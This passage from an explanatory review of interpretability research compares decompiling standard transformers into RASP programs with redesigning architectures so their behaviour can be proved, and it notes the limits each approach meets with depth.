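Others prefer to work with the models people already use. Baroni and colleagues expect training without normalization to work only for small language models, so they remove it after training. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues extract programs from transformers trained in the standard way in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026). They prove that a GPT-2-style model has an exactly equivalent program if its normalization is linear. Their method assumes the model doesn't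 use rotary positions.

The exact program is usually far too long to read, because it has separate variables for different paths. For models with four heads per layer that find the most frequent character in a string, it has 56 lines with one layer and 16,201,616 with four. Huang and colleagues then remove everything that doesn't noticeably affect the output, which leaves three lines in both cases. This worked for all eight algorithmic tasks on which a model could handle longer inputs than it was trained on, and for none of the three on which no model could. The exact program comes with a theorem, but Huang and colleagues only test the short one, and accept it if it gives the same answers as the model on at least 90% of random samples.

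A proof about a redesigned model doesn't apply to the models people actually use, which is the main argument against redesign. The main argument against waiting for better understanding is that some obstacles, such as the softmax denominator, come from the architecture, so explaining the weights won't remove them. The evidence favours redesign for making one layer easy to split, but neither approach handles depth well yet. AI systems now write machine-checked proofs that are millions of lines long, which makes the general arguments easier to write but doesn't reduce the number of cases a proof has to check.

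A fair comparison would be to train max-of-K models with bilinear attention and see whether they give tighter bounds than the softmax models for the same computation. None of these studies includes that comparison.
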